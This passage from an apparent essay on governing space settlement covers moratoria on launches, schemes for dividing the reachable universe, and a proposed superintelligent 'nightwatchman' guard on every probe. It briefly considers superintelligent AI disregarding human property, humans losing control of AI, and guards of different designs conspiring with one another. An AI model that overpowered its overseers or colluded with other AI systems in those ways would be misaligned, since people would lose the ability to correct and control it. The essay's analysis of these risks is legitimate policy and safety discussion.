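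Ordinary laws work partly by threatening punishment, which is no use here. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they might then prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to someone else. On this argument, governments must prevent such violations before they happen.

The other prohibitions also depend on controlling the first launches. A ban on universe-destroying weapons would be useless if it missed a single settlement capable of building one. The authors warn that settlers who left before the guards were ready might outrun or overpower any sent after them. The authors would therefore accept launching probes later so that people could reflect enough before choosing the rules.

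They concede that a code for the whole universe could lock in a mistake, especially if the code were hard to change. A temporary moratorium carries less of this risk, because governments can lift a ban they regret but may be unable to recall probes that have already left. The moratorium loses this advantage if it never ends, as Hanson fears.

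## The case for dividing the reachable universe in advance

Dividing the reachable universe in advance would decide who owns what before anyone sets out, while a moratorium postpones that question. If every galaxy already had an owner and everyone respected the titles, a settler would gain nothing by arriving first.

The most developed scheme comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 under the name "Plan A" by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China put nearly all advanced AI chips under joint inspection, hold AI at about the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s, and allow superintelligence only in 2040. The plan for space appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott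 Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains that the team kept this material out of the main text because they worried that discussing which type of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview about the plan, report that the team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

### The AI 2040 scheme

The scheme would give everyone a claim on roughly a ten-billionth of all space resources. People could trade these claims, so someone who had no use for other galaxies could sell them for assets on Earth, and someone who wanted a hundred could buy them. The supplement considers making people wait before they sell, while acknowledging that this is somewhat paternalistic. A wait would help because nobody yet knows what a galaxy is worth, and anyone who sold in the first week would be dealing with the few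 buyers who had thought hard about it. In the epilogue, 10% of resources also go to people who behaved altruistically. That part looks weak, because such a large prize would attract many people who are merely good at looking altruistic.

Owners could do almost anything with their galaxies except keep slaves or torture anyone. These limits would be hard to write because someone would have to decide which experiences count as bad, including for minds very unlike ours. The supplement accepts that even advanced AI might need to reflect for some time before it could decide. Forethought notes that the supplement also suggests putting an AI guard on every probe so that no colony can seize what belongs to others.

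Some critics think such limits are far too weak. A religious movement or a dictatorship could fill its galaxies with obedient subjects without enslaving or torturing anybody, at least on a narrow definition. Defenders reply that people often fought wars over religion in the past, and that agreeing to live and let live turned out better than most of the alternatives. They also doubt that any dogma would survive unchanged for more than a few thousand years. But beliefs might not keep drifting as they always have. Believers could ask an AI to keep them faithful, and once a few had done so, others might feel pressure to prove their loyalty in the same way. Giving shares to individuals instead of governments would help, because a dictatorship that received a share in proportion to its population might rule that part of the universe permanently.

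The supplement also raises the possibility of releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. Early mistakes would then affect only part of the universe. Little would be lost at first. At Ord's rate of loss, about four of the 20 billion reachable galaxies become unreachable each year, so waiting a thousand years would lose about 4,000. The later stages need more care because, if each wait were ten times as long as the last, the final tenth would become available after ten billion years, when most of the galaxies reachable today would already be out of reach.

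Another version would allocate the universe in stages, by distance. The world would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and assign each further shell of 1,000 light years later, through a contest or a civic process. At that thickness, covering the reachable universe would take 16.5 million rounds, so the shells would have to get much thicker. Allocating in stages is still attractive because people could fix a bad rule between rounds.

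### What an equal share would contain

Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among 8 billion people would give each person 2.5 galaxies. The share would be 2.2 galaxies using Ord's unrounded count, or 1.25 using MacAskill and Moorhouse's lower figure. Based on Ord's range for the total number of stars, each person would get between 125 billion and 12.5 trillion stars.

These shares would differ a lot in value. If probes could not average more than half the speed of light, seven out of eight titles would be worthless. Owners of galaxies near the edge would have to launch soon or lose them. A fair scheme would probably give each person a mixture of near and far galaxies, or a share in a common pool, so that everyone bore these risks equally.

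Dividing the universe by present wealth would be very different from dividing it equally. *if stars were given out today* works out what each person would get, using the bank UBS's report on global wealth. The version below covers only the Milky Way, where an equal share would be about 12.5 stars.

| Net worth (US dollars) | Share of population | Share of wealth | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
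| Less than 10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.16 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 3.7 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 30 |
| More than 1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 400 |

The average millionaire would get 2,500 times as much as the average person in the poorest group. But if the division covered the whole reachable universe, each person in that group would still get the equivalent of about 3% of the Milky Way, which is billions of stars. So the case for equal shares can't rest on anyone having too little to meet their needs.

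### When people can be copied

Digital people, minds that run as software, would make it hard to give everyone an equal share. Suppose the world promises to divide a tenth of the universe equally among everyone alive in a hundred years. Shortly before the deadline, a digital person starts copying herself once a day, and each copy does the same. After 33 days there are more than 8 billion of her, and if 8 billion other people are alive, she and her copies are entitled to about half of that tenth. Everyone else can predict this and has to copy themselves too, so most of the galaxies go to whoever has the most computers.

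One solution is to treat a person and all her copies as a single claimant, which works well at first but less well as the copies' lives diverge. A copy who has lived apart from the original for 500 years, with her own friends and opinions, seems like a separate person, and denying her a share seems as unfair as denying one to a twin. People could also get around the rule by having very many children and raising or designing them to be loyal. A government that tried to stop this would have to decide how much parents may influence their children.

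A simpler solution is to close the register, so that everyone alive on a certain date gets a share and copies have to live on the share of the person they came from. A billion copies of one person would still have at least 125 stars each. The date should already have passed when the parties announce it, or people will rush to add names. But a closed register gives nothing to anyone who comes into existence later, unless an owner chooses to share.

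### Would selling bring back today's inequality?

Critics of *AI 2040* object most strongly to letting people sell their galaxies. If the rich can buy everyone else's, the distribution of wealth in the decade when AGI happens to arrive could determine who owns the universe forever. Russia tried something similar after the Soviet Union collapsed. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, most people sold them cheaply, and within about a decade a few owners controlled much of the industry.

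The critics add that this inequality could affect how long people live, as well as what luxuries they have. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one. If energy ultimately limits how long someone can live and think, the owner of a thousand galaxies could live a thousand times as long as the owner of one.

The likelihood of a sell-off depends on how much buyers could pay. People own about $60,000 each on average. If all the galaxies together were worth as much as everything people own now, each galaxy would cost about $24,000, and one person's share would be worth $60,000. That price would tempt almost anyone who had less than $10,000, but buyers couldn't pay it. If millionaires spent a tenth of their wealth on buying out everyone who had less than $100,000, they could offer only about $1,400 a galaxy, and many people would hold out for more.

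The comparison with Russia is also weaker in the world that *AI 2040* describes. Many Russians sold because they needed the money. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would pay every citizen a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Few people would then have to sell a galaxy to cover living expenses, though many might still sell because they didn't care about galaxies. The resulting distribution would reflect people's preferences as well as their wealth, which is better than Russia's outcome, but the sellers' descendants would have no say in the sales that affected them.

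The critics would ban all transfers, including loans against a share and thousand-year leases. Similar bans already exist. Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits, most countries forbid people to sell their organs, and nobody may sell himself into slavery. One objection is that a ban would block trades that benefit both sides. Someone who cares only about life on Earth couldn't sell galaxies he will never use to someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people.

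A partial ban would avoid most of this loss. If owners could sell everything except a thousandth of their share, nobody could end up with fewer than 125 million stars, which would resolve the worry about poverty. But a partial ban wouldn't prevent a few people from owning nearly everything, and if they used their wealth to influence governments or rewrite the laws, even the protected thousandth might not be safe. People who worry mainly about power should therefore want a limit on how much anyone can buy.

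### Who is missing, and who gets to bargain

Whoever negotiates the division will be tempted to favour themselves. In a discussion of *on owning galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader quoted a satire by Vladlen Bakhnov in which six great dictatorships divide their solar system's other six planets among themselves, centuries before anyone can fly to them. A poorer country demands a planet too and ends up with the Sun. It then bills its neighbour for sunlight and threatens to bomb that country if it doesn't pay. Spain and Portugal made a similar arrangement in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands between them.

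Future people can't take part in the negotiations. If humanity survives, nearly everyone who ever lives will be born after any cut-off date, and equal shares for 8 billion people would look to them like an inheritance for a tiny aristocracy. Supporters of prior division can reply that open competition would also exclude future people, along with most people alive today. A division could also hold back part of the universe for later generations, which is the best argument for staged release.

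AI systems raise a harder problem. Excluding any that turn out to be persons would be unjust, but *dos capital* argues that AIs with a right to own capital would end up controlling all of it, since they would earn the best returns and could be copied far more easily than humans. The parties probably can't resolve this before they know what AI systems are like, which is another reason to keep most of the universe in reserve.

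A division can also do harm before it happens. The supplement points out that if people expect to divide the future according to bargaining power, they will spend the intelligence explosion trying to improve their positions instead of cooperating to reduce its risks. Critics reply that the supplement's own scheme has the same fault. If money buys galaxies, people will try to get as rich as possible before the division and resist any safety measure that might delay their payoff.

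A formula based on facts that nobody can now change, such as each country's population in 2020, would remove this incentive. But as with a moratorium, a country confident of winning the race will hold out for more.

### Would anyone honour the titles?

*on owning galaxies* dismisses the idea, arguing that property rights depend on force, whether the owner's or a government's, and that a superintelligence would have more force than anyone. The Aztecs, for example, had plenty of gold, and the Spanish took it. Even an AI that respected contracts could persuade people to sign everything away, because it would be a far better negotiator than any human. And an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

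In the same discussion, Alexander replied that some kinds of AI would leave property intact. Companies now try to train their models to follow a written specification, whose instructions include serving users and obeying the law. If that training succeeds, superintelligent AI might simply give good advice to existing institutions, and money could survive because the people in charge would have little time or desire to abolish it. But others pointed out that the people who write the specification would then hold the power, and ordinary owners would keep only what those people allowed.

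A different reply draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who used game theory to explain why animals often respect each other's territory. Suppose a territory is worth 10 points, losing a fight takes away 30, and each animal arrives first half the time. If first arrivals always fight to keep the territory and latecomers always give way, each animal averages 5. An animal that always fights also gets 10 when it arrives first. When it arrives second, it has an even chance of winning 10 or losing 30, which averages −10. Its overall average is 0, so it does worse than the animals that follow the rule, even though no authority punishes it.

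This explains why AIs of similar strength might respect each other's property, but not why they would respect ours, since a superintelligence would almost never lose a fight with humans. An AI that robbed humans might weaken a convention that protected it from other AIs. But *on owning galaxies* predicts that AIs will respect human contracts no more than people respect the boundaries that dogs mark out for each other.

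The objection is therefore very strong if humans lose control of AI, but in that case a moratorium and every other plan for who should own the universe would fail too. If humans keep control, the objection's strength depends on how the world divides the universe. A benevolent AI might well ignore a rule that gave galaxies to whoever owned certain shares in 2030. It would have much less reason to overturn an equal division, which it might have chosen anyway.

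Property rights in space would also last only as long as other humans respected them. *dos capital* asks why anyone should expect a society to respect private ownership of whole galaxies forever, when some of the people who predict this also want heavy taxes on wealth. A division that most people considered fair would be more likely to last, though people have no experience of keeping agreements for a million years.

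### Equal shares, auctions, lotteries and reserves

The table compares four ways to divide the universe.

| Method | Fairness | Incentive to race | Room for correction | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Good for people on the register, bad for everyone later | Low if the cut-off date has passed | Low, unless release is in stages | Needs a register and a rule about copies |
| Auction for money | Favours people who are already rich | High, because people rush to get rich first | Low once the buyers have settled | Easy to run, but losers may refuse to accept the result |
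| Lottery | Equal chances, very unequal results | Low | Low once the winners have settled | Easy to run, but most people would have nothing to lose by breaking it |
| Collective reserve | Can include future people and AI systems | Low for galaxies, but people may compete to control the reserve | High | Needs an honest institution that lasts |

A big advantage of an auction is that galaxies go to the people who want them most. But if galaxies sold for less than 1% of the world's wealth, a government a thousand years later might well declare the sale unfair and cancel it, or shoot down the owners' probes. Bidding with money causes both the unfairness and the low prices. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island by giving everyone the same number of clamshells to bid with. The same method could work for galaxies. People who wanted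 nearby ones could spend all their shells on a few, and people who wanted as many stars as possible could buy unpopular galaxies near the edge of the reachable universe.

A lottery that gave everything to one person in a thousand would give each winner 2,500 galaxies. Only someone who values galaxies in proportion to their number would be as happy with that chance as with 2.5 galaxies for certain. Lotteries are more useful for small decisions, such as which of two people gets the nearer of two similar galaxies.

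A collective reserve is the easiest scheme to correct later, but it depends the most on its managers. They might keep postponing the release of galaxies, as Hanson fears a moratorium's enforcers would, or give the galaxies to their friends. Fixed release dates would limit delays, and requiring each release to be divided equally would limit favoritism. The most promising scheme is probably to divide a small part of the universe equally now, by clamshell auction, and hold the rest in reserve until people know more about copies, AI systems and what galaxies are good for.

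Whichever method the parties choose, they will have to enforce it before the probes leave, because even a clear legal title may not be enough to evict a trespasser who has already settled a distant galaxy. Prior division would therefore need its own ban on launches to any galaxy that belongs to someone else or is still in the reserve.

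## The view that distant settlements are dangerous however claims are divided

A ban on trespassing would keep settlers out of other people's galaxies but would not control what they did in their own, which some writers think is the greater danger. They expect that if civilisation scatters across billions of galaxies, a few settlements will eventually do something terrible, even if nobody raced to found them and everyone received a fair share.

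### Why distance defeats punishment

The threat of punishment deters people only if the authorities can find out about a crime, reach the offender and overpower him. If settlers two million light years away broke the rules, people here would not find out for two million years, and a police force that left at once would take at least another two million years to arrive. By then the offenders would have had at least four million years to benefit from the crime, and the police might find only their remote descendants. The police might also lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect defenders to have the advantage over attackers, and that advantage would protect criminals as well as everyone else.

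Distant settlements would be hard to control long before they reached other galaxies. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. Light takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star. Nobody knows how quickly control weakens as the delay grows, and very long-lived rulers might be more patient than those of the 19th century, but a delay of two million years to another galaxy would be eight million times as long as three months.

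Private agreements have the same problem. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some of his resources to create pure pleasure, which Andy values, and in return Andy runs copies of Earl in the Andromeda galaxy. Normally each could stop as soon as the other cheated. But if Andy cheated, Earl would keep his side of the deal for two million years before the news reached him. He might never find out, because from that distance a computer running copies of Earl would probably look the same as one running anything else.

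### What one settlement could do to the rest

Two of the dangers do not depend on unknown physics. Settlers with a valid claim to their own galaxy could still send probes to take other people's galaxies, which might start a race that consumed much of what everyone wanted. A cruel or misguided settlement could also create far more suffering than factory farming does today, although this depends partly on whether digital minds can suffer.

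The third danger, a catastrophe that destroys every settlement, is much more speculative. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone lists ten possible causes and guesses the probability that each is possible. The most discussed is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if someone pushed a small region into a more stable one, the change would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Stone gives this a 50% chance of being possible. He gives 20% to strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact, and 10% to several wilder ideas, such as altering the laws of physics. He is certain that someone could build self-replicating probes to hunt down civilisations, and 75% confident that the probes could destroy a galactic one. The researcher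 Lukas Finnveden replied that an advanced civilisation could probably detect and destroy such probes early.

Stone argues that even a tiny risk per star system becomes a near certainty across enough systems and enough time. Ord illustrated this with a simple model in a comment on the post. In it, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. People can resettle a dead planet as long as at least one other survives the century.

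*Ord's model, with numbers he calls arbitrary*

| Planets settled | Chance per century of losing everything |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1 million | 63% |

The first few planets make humanity much safer because they serve as backups for one another. After the sixth, each new planet adds more danger than protection. If 100 billion star systems could each destroy the galaxy, keeping the total risk to 1% per century would require each system's risk to be one in ten trillion. This is a better argument against unlimited settlement than a general fear of war, because even a friendly settlement could have an accident.

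However, the model treats each planet's risk as independent of the others, and another commenter, Michael St Jules, objected that Stone was overstating that independence. If vacuum decay is impossible, a billion settlements could attempt it for a billion years and nothing would happen. The total risk from vacuum decay therefore cannot exceed the chance that someone could trigger it. Finnveden pointed out that the survey behind Stone's 50% asked only whether vacuum decay was possible in principle, and gave a much lower figure for causing it deliberately. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about 25%, which is well short of inevitable but still an alarming chance that any settlement could destroy the rest.

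Distance also gives some protection against vacuum decay. Olson points out that settlers in seven out of eight galaxies could never get a message back to the Milky Way. A bubble of vacuum decay from those galaxies could never reach it either, because it too cannot travel faster than light. A bubble could still arrive from the other 2.5 billion or so galaxies.

Mass suffering doesn't spread this way. With billions of independent settlements, some will almost certainly be horrific, but doubling the number of settlements would roughly double the good ones too. Whether the horrific ones are a reason not to settle depends on whether happiness in one place can make up for torture in another, and some people think it never can. If space favours defenders, a peaceful settlement could survive among hostile ones, which Avi Parrack, also responding to Stone, had once found reassuring. But the same advantage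 would protect a settlement that tortured its inhabitants from anyone who came to rescue them.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

If punishment can't reach a distant settlement in time, enforcement has to be in place there already. In August 2026, Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would enforce the short universal code on property, weapons and suffering.

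The guard would have to remain more powerful than everyone else in its star system combined. It would monitor industrial growth and check that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which describes a guard that keeps the peace on Earth, also treats rival superintelligences as the biggest threat to the guard. The nightwatchman would let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board, so the guards would spread as fast as the settlers. It would probably also have to inspect how people used their computers. If Earl and Andy wanted, the guard in Andromeda could check that Andy was keeping his side of the bargain. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that guards could collect taxes to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as defence against aliens.

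A probe that is very slow or cannot copy itself is harmless and wouldn't need a guard, but nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be to pose a threat.

Forethought wants the guards to be reliable enough that the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, is well below one. With at least 10²¹ stars to guard, each guard's chance of ever failing would have to be well below one in 10²¹. Nobody could establish that by testing. Forethought hopes backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about the software will be enough. But a proof can show only that a program meets its specification, and someone would still have to specify what counts as mass suffering.

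The guards will also need new instructions. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update these, for example when everyone votes for a new prohibition or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. Votes from Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, and the result would take as long to get back. A warning about a new weapon might arrive long after someone in Andromeda had invented it, and the expansion of the universe will eventually cut off the most distant guards from all updates. Forethought doesn't expect this to matter much, because it thinks scientists will have discovered nearly all the dangers before the first launch. That may be right, but it would require settlers to wait until science was almost finished. The proposal therefore includes its own moratorium, which could last much longer than it takes to agree on who owns what.

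Forethought concedes several drawbacks. The worst is the risk of locking in a bad code, which is hard to prevent through design. A code that is too broad could prevent moral progress. If it is too narrow, people will find ways around it, and if it is too easy to change, criminals may change it. Someone who learned to forge updates could take over every settlement without fighting.

A flaw shared by all the guards would be almost as bad, because the guards would be stronger than everyone they were guarding. Using different designs would limit the damage from any one flaw but make it more likely that some guards were flawed. If each design had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design would mean a 1% chance that every guard was faulty. Using ten independent designs would mean almost a 10% chance that at least one design was faulty, which would be almost ten times the risk if a single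 unguarded settlement could destroy the universe. Putting several guards of different designs on each probe and requiring most of them to agree might help, as long as they didn't conspire with one another.

Forethought thinks a guard might also have to watch every large industrial facility in its star system, though it would accept looser checks for lesser offences, since a few people evading galactic taxes would not be catastrophic. The smaller the dangerous objects are, the broader the surveillance would have to be. If a self-copying payload could weigh 30 grams, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a guard that watched only large factories could miss the payload, though it would probably notice the launcher. Preventing mass suffering seems to require more intrusive surveillance, because the guard would have to know what was happening inside people's computers. Some people would think any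 future under such a guard was worse, however rarely it intervened.

The guards might be able to switch themselves off once settlers have reached every star system they can and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, because a catastrophe in one could then no longer spread to the rest. Forethought suggests that most people who ever live might live after that point, so only a small fraction would ever have been under surveillance. But nothing would then stop a settlement from torturing its own inhabitants, and the wait would be something like 150 billion years, based on the figures for cosmic expansion.

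Forethought would not trust any present government with this technology, because the same surveillance could track down dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably enforce the narrow code and nothing else, but says it would probably oppose the nightwatchman without that guarantee. This condition is sensible, but nobody can meet it today, so the nightwatchman is not yet an alternative to a moratorium. Anyone who accepts Forethought's reasoning has to support holding back dangerous launches until somebody can meet it.

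A reader of the Forethought essay suggested using the time to increase everyone's resources in stages, rather than giving people their share of the universe at once. The world could multiply resources by ten, see what went wrong, and repeat this within the solar system before anyone left it. This seems a good idea because people could test the guards while they were still close enough to repair, but it would not reveal problems that appear only after a million years of isolation.

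### Staying at home

Deudney would go much further and prohibit space colonies, while keeping satellites and other projects that help protect the Earth. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that expanding into space makes humanity less likely to survive. The engineer Kenneth Roy sets out the main reasons in a critical review. Anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. A space habitat is so easy to wreck that its rulers might have to control everyone inside it. Isolated settlers could develop into new species, especially if they used genetic engineering, and some might be hostile to humans. An agreement not to engineer new species would fail if a single distant settlement ignored it.

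Torres's 2018 paper adds an argument about why the settlements would fight. No government could keep order across such distances, so each settlement would have to defend itself. It would know little about the intentions of neighbours with alien bodies and ideologies, and might attack them for fear that they would attack first. Torres concluded that settling the galaxy would make civilisation less secure.

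Distance weakens this argument because it obstructs armies as much as police. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight each other because they hardly interact. It also quotes Deudney's own view that beam weapons could strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles cross the Earth, but would lose this advantage farther out. Finnveden adds that a target can keep moving unpredictably. An attacker ten light years away would see where the target was ten years ago, and the beam would take another ten years to arrive. Together with Ćirković's points about the resources needed to send an army across interstellar space, this makes endless war between the stars look unlikely. But distance would not stop vacuum decay, which does not need to be aimed at a target.

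Deudney's fears are more convincing near Earth, where attackers can hit their targets. Roy, who rejects most of the book, still worries about one deranged person in control of an asteroid or a starship, and describes a space shuttle moving at a tenth of the speed of light as a "planet killer". That is an exaggeration, since a 100-ton shuttle at that speed would release about 10,000 megatons, more than all the world's nuclear weapons but roughly a ten-thousandth of the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. It would still be an unprecedented disaster. But forbidding people to leave the solar system would not prevent it, and asteroid deflection also protects the Earth. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, a legal article, favours regulation that weighs such risks against one another without unduly impeding useful activity.

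Stone is less hostile to settlement than his title suggests. By "probably" he means just over a 50% chance, and he would ban interstellar travel only until someone has solved the problem of governing a galaxy. He doesn't think a slow ship launched in the next few decades would ruin everything, because faster ships could catch up with the settlers and invite them to join whatever system of government had emerged. The settlers might refuse, and might be hard to dislodge.

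Stone's ban could easily last forever, because the condition for lifting it is so demanding. A system of government would have to travel with or ahead of the settlers, be impossible to overthrow or evade, know every route to universal catastrophe or mass suffering, see anyone taking one, have the power to stop them, and be able to absorb or work with alien civilisations. Stone remarks that this is close to a description of God. Nobody could be sure that a list of possible catastrophes was complete, and Stone thinks his own covers less than half of them.

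### A permanent ban needs permanent enforcement

Finnveden expects people to find a solution if settlement would otherwise be disastrous. Stone hopes so too, but replies that a single mission able to keep spreading would almost inevitably lead to a galactic civilisation. This is a good reason to stop the first careless launch, but also the main problem with trying to stop every launch forever, because, as Hanson warned, one escape could undo every earlier success.

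If enforcers kept the chance of anyone escaping to 0.1% per century, a ban lasting one century would have a 99.9% chance of working. But the chance of getting through a million years without an escape would be about one in 20,000, and a million years is a short time by the standards of this subject. A permanent ban would therefore probably end in the unguarded expansion it was supposed to prevent. The people who escaped would be those most willing to defy everyone else, and they would find the rest of the galaxy empty. If guarded settlers had already spread through it, fugitives would have far less room to grow.

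The enforcers would also need many of the powers that make the nightwatchman frightening. They would have to watch every factory that might build a probe, wherever people lived. Roy asks whether one government could control thousands of settlements scattered as far as the Oort cloud, the shell of comets around the solar system. Parts of that cloud are probably more than a light year away, so messages would take over a year to arrive, far longer than the three-month delay that past empires could manage. To maintain a permanent ban, the enforcers might therefore have to keep people out of the outer solar system too, or send guards there.

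Forgoing distant settlements wouldn't remove the dangerous technologies. Roy argues that people will develop advanced AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering on Earth anyway because they are so useful, and that only a totalitarian world government could stop them. If vacuum decay takes no more energy than a Dyson swarm can supply, someone could trigger it without leaving the solar system. Staying there would reduce the number of people who might do so, but it wouldn't restrain aliens, and it would leave humanity without distant settlements that could survive ordinary disasters.

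Ord suggests allowing settlements that couldn't cause a universal catastrophe. Some might have no people and just collect energy for later. Others might house people in low-tech utopias, or in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. This would save much of what a permanent ban would waste. But people in a low-tech utopia might eventually want better technology, and those in a virtual world might want to get out. Most inhabited settlements would therefore still need a guard to stop them, for as long as the settlement lasted.

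## Would the first to launch keep the universe?

The case for a moratorium depends on the assumption that an early lead could become permanent. That might happen if someone took most of the Sun's energy while rivals were still getting started, or if someone sent probes to other galaxies and held whatever the probes reached. These claims need separate tests, because a year's head start matters far more in an industry that doubles every few months than on a journey of two million years.

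### How a small lead grows in the solar system

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how machines might turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. They use a tenth of the power to throw rock and metal into space. Factories turn half of that material into solar collectors, which beam power back to speed up the digging. Each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. Pulling the planet apart takes as much energy as the Sun emits in about 80 minutes, so the main difficulty is getting started. In the model, the machines finish after 31 years and remove most of the planet in the last four.

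On these assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors lifts enough material in a year to make more than a hundred square kilometres of new collectors. So despite the five-year delay, the swarm's power doubles about every eight months once the first batches are working. A one-year lead would then give the leader almost three times as much power as a follower growing at the same rate. If industry doubled faster, the same lead would give a much larger advantage.

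*How many times more industry the leader would have*

| Doubling time | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 2 |
| 8 months | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 2 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 4,096 |

While both sides keep growing, this ratio stays the same. The lead becomes permanent only when the leader runs out of room to grow and the follower can't use what remains. Suppose both build until they have captured all the sunlight. With eight-month doublings and a one-year lead, the follower gets about a quarter of the Sun's energy, which is trillions of times what humanity uses now. With one-month doublings and the same one-year lead, it gets about a four-thousandth. It would still be extremely rich, but the leader could probably overpower it at any time.

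The Effective Altruism Forum post that divides the contest into three stages (Earth, the Sun and the galaxy) claims that a thousandth of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. That figure looks wrong. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a thousandth is 3.8 × 10²³ watts. People use about 20 trillion watts, counting what power stations waste as heat, so this is about 19 billion times human energy use, or about two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the collectors turned only a third of the light into useful power, the ratios would fall to about 6 billion and 700,000. The post's 700 million is a thousand times 700,000, so it may be the figure for a complete swarm. But if the comparison is with human industry, the post greatly understates the leader's advantage.

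The post also estimates that if one party spent $500 million to start the process, a rival who began four years later would need about 80 times as much, or $40 billion, to catch up. Many governments could afford $40 billion, but they would have more trouble building and launching that much equipment before the leader's equipment had doubled several more times.

The leader might also shut others out, since collectors close to the Sun shade the ones behind them. But shading could help a latecomer just as much. A complete shell at half Mercury's distance from the Sun would need only a quarter as much material as one at Mercury's distance, so anyone who could make collectors that survived the heat could block the light from reaching a bigger swarm farther out. To keep the Sun's light, the leader would have to use threats or force to stop others from building inside its swarm's orbit.

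### Would rivals let anyone get ahead?

Critics of the post doubt that such a lead would arise. In the discussion, Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked what justified the author's estimate that a swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build. The author called it a subjective opinion, based partly on experiments with Armstrong and Sandberg's model. According to a follow-up comment, a million-ton space colony that doubled every month could reach the mass of Mercury in about four years, if limits such as waste heat are ignored.

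The same commenter argued that rivals would not wait. Anyone who could build self-replicating factories in space could presumably build them on Earth too, and every country with the technology would start expanding at once. Waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. The post's author answered that a weaker country might still win by concentrating on space while the others spent their effort on Earth.

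The critics are probably right that no country would choose to fall behind, but a country might have no choice. If it were a year behind in AI or robotics, it could not start at the same time as the leader, and with monthly doublings a year's delay would be decisive.

Another commenter suspects that the contest would end before anyone needed to go to space, because Earth leaves so much room for growth. Human energy use could double about 12 times before it equalled half the sunlight the planet receives. A leader that was a year ahead and doubled its energy use every month would finish all 12 doublings before its rival began. It might then disarm everyone else or buy them out, leaving no one to compete with it for the Sun's energy. If it did neither, the follower could catch up once the leader reached Earth's limit, unless the leader had already moved into space, where the Sun allows about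 32 further doublings.

The post's very rough guess is that about 70% of the long-term future will be decided on Earth and 30% in the solar system, with almost nothing decided by a race to the stars. That order makes sense. Whoever controlled the solar system could stop others from launching, so there would be a race to the stars only if several parties shared control of it or if someone launched before anyone controlled it.

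### From Mercury to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg leave rivalry out of their main calculation. They imagine all of humanity cooperating to settle the universe, because they want to know whether settling it is physically possible.

Once the swarm exists, fixed launchers accelerate the probes, so the probes don't have to carry fuel for speeding up. The launchers could be coilguns, which push a projectile along a barrel with magnetic fields, or lasers. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of the launcher's energy ends up in the probe.

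The probe still needs a rocket to stop, and the rocket makes up almost all of its mass. A fission rocket that slows a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light weighs about 31 tons at launch, rounded up to 35. Fusion and antimatter rockets are more efficient, so they can stop a probe from higher speeds.

*Armstrong and Sandberg's options for a 30-gram replicator*

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to power every launch |
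|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

Armstrong and Sandberg's count of galaxies is lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because they include only bright ones. The fastest probes need spares because they may hit dust on the way. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing less than two billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Sending 40 probes to each galaxy should get at least one through.

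Two or three generations of replicators would be enough to reach nearly every star in those galaxies.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. The number of spares needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. If dangerous grains were ten times as common as they assume, a probe crossing the longest distances at 99% of light speed would need more than 700 trillion spares instead of 40. Dust would affect slower probes on shorter journeys much less. Dust is also thicker inside the Milky Way, so the first probes might have to go to staging posts some 10,000 light years outside it before anyone could launch probes to distant galaxies.

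The size of the replicator matters even more for a race. If it weighed 500 tons, powering the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years, depending on the rocket. A first mover could not then finish the launches in six hours, and rivals would have centuries to respond.

### Leaving first and arriving first

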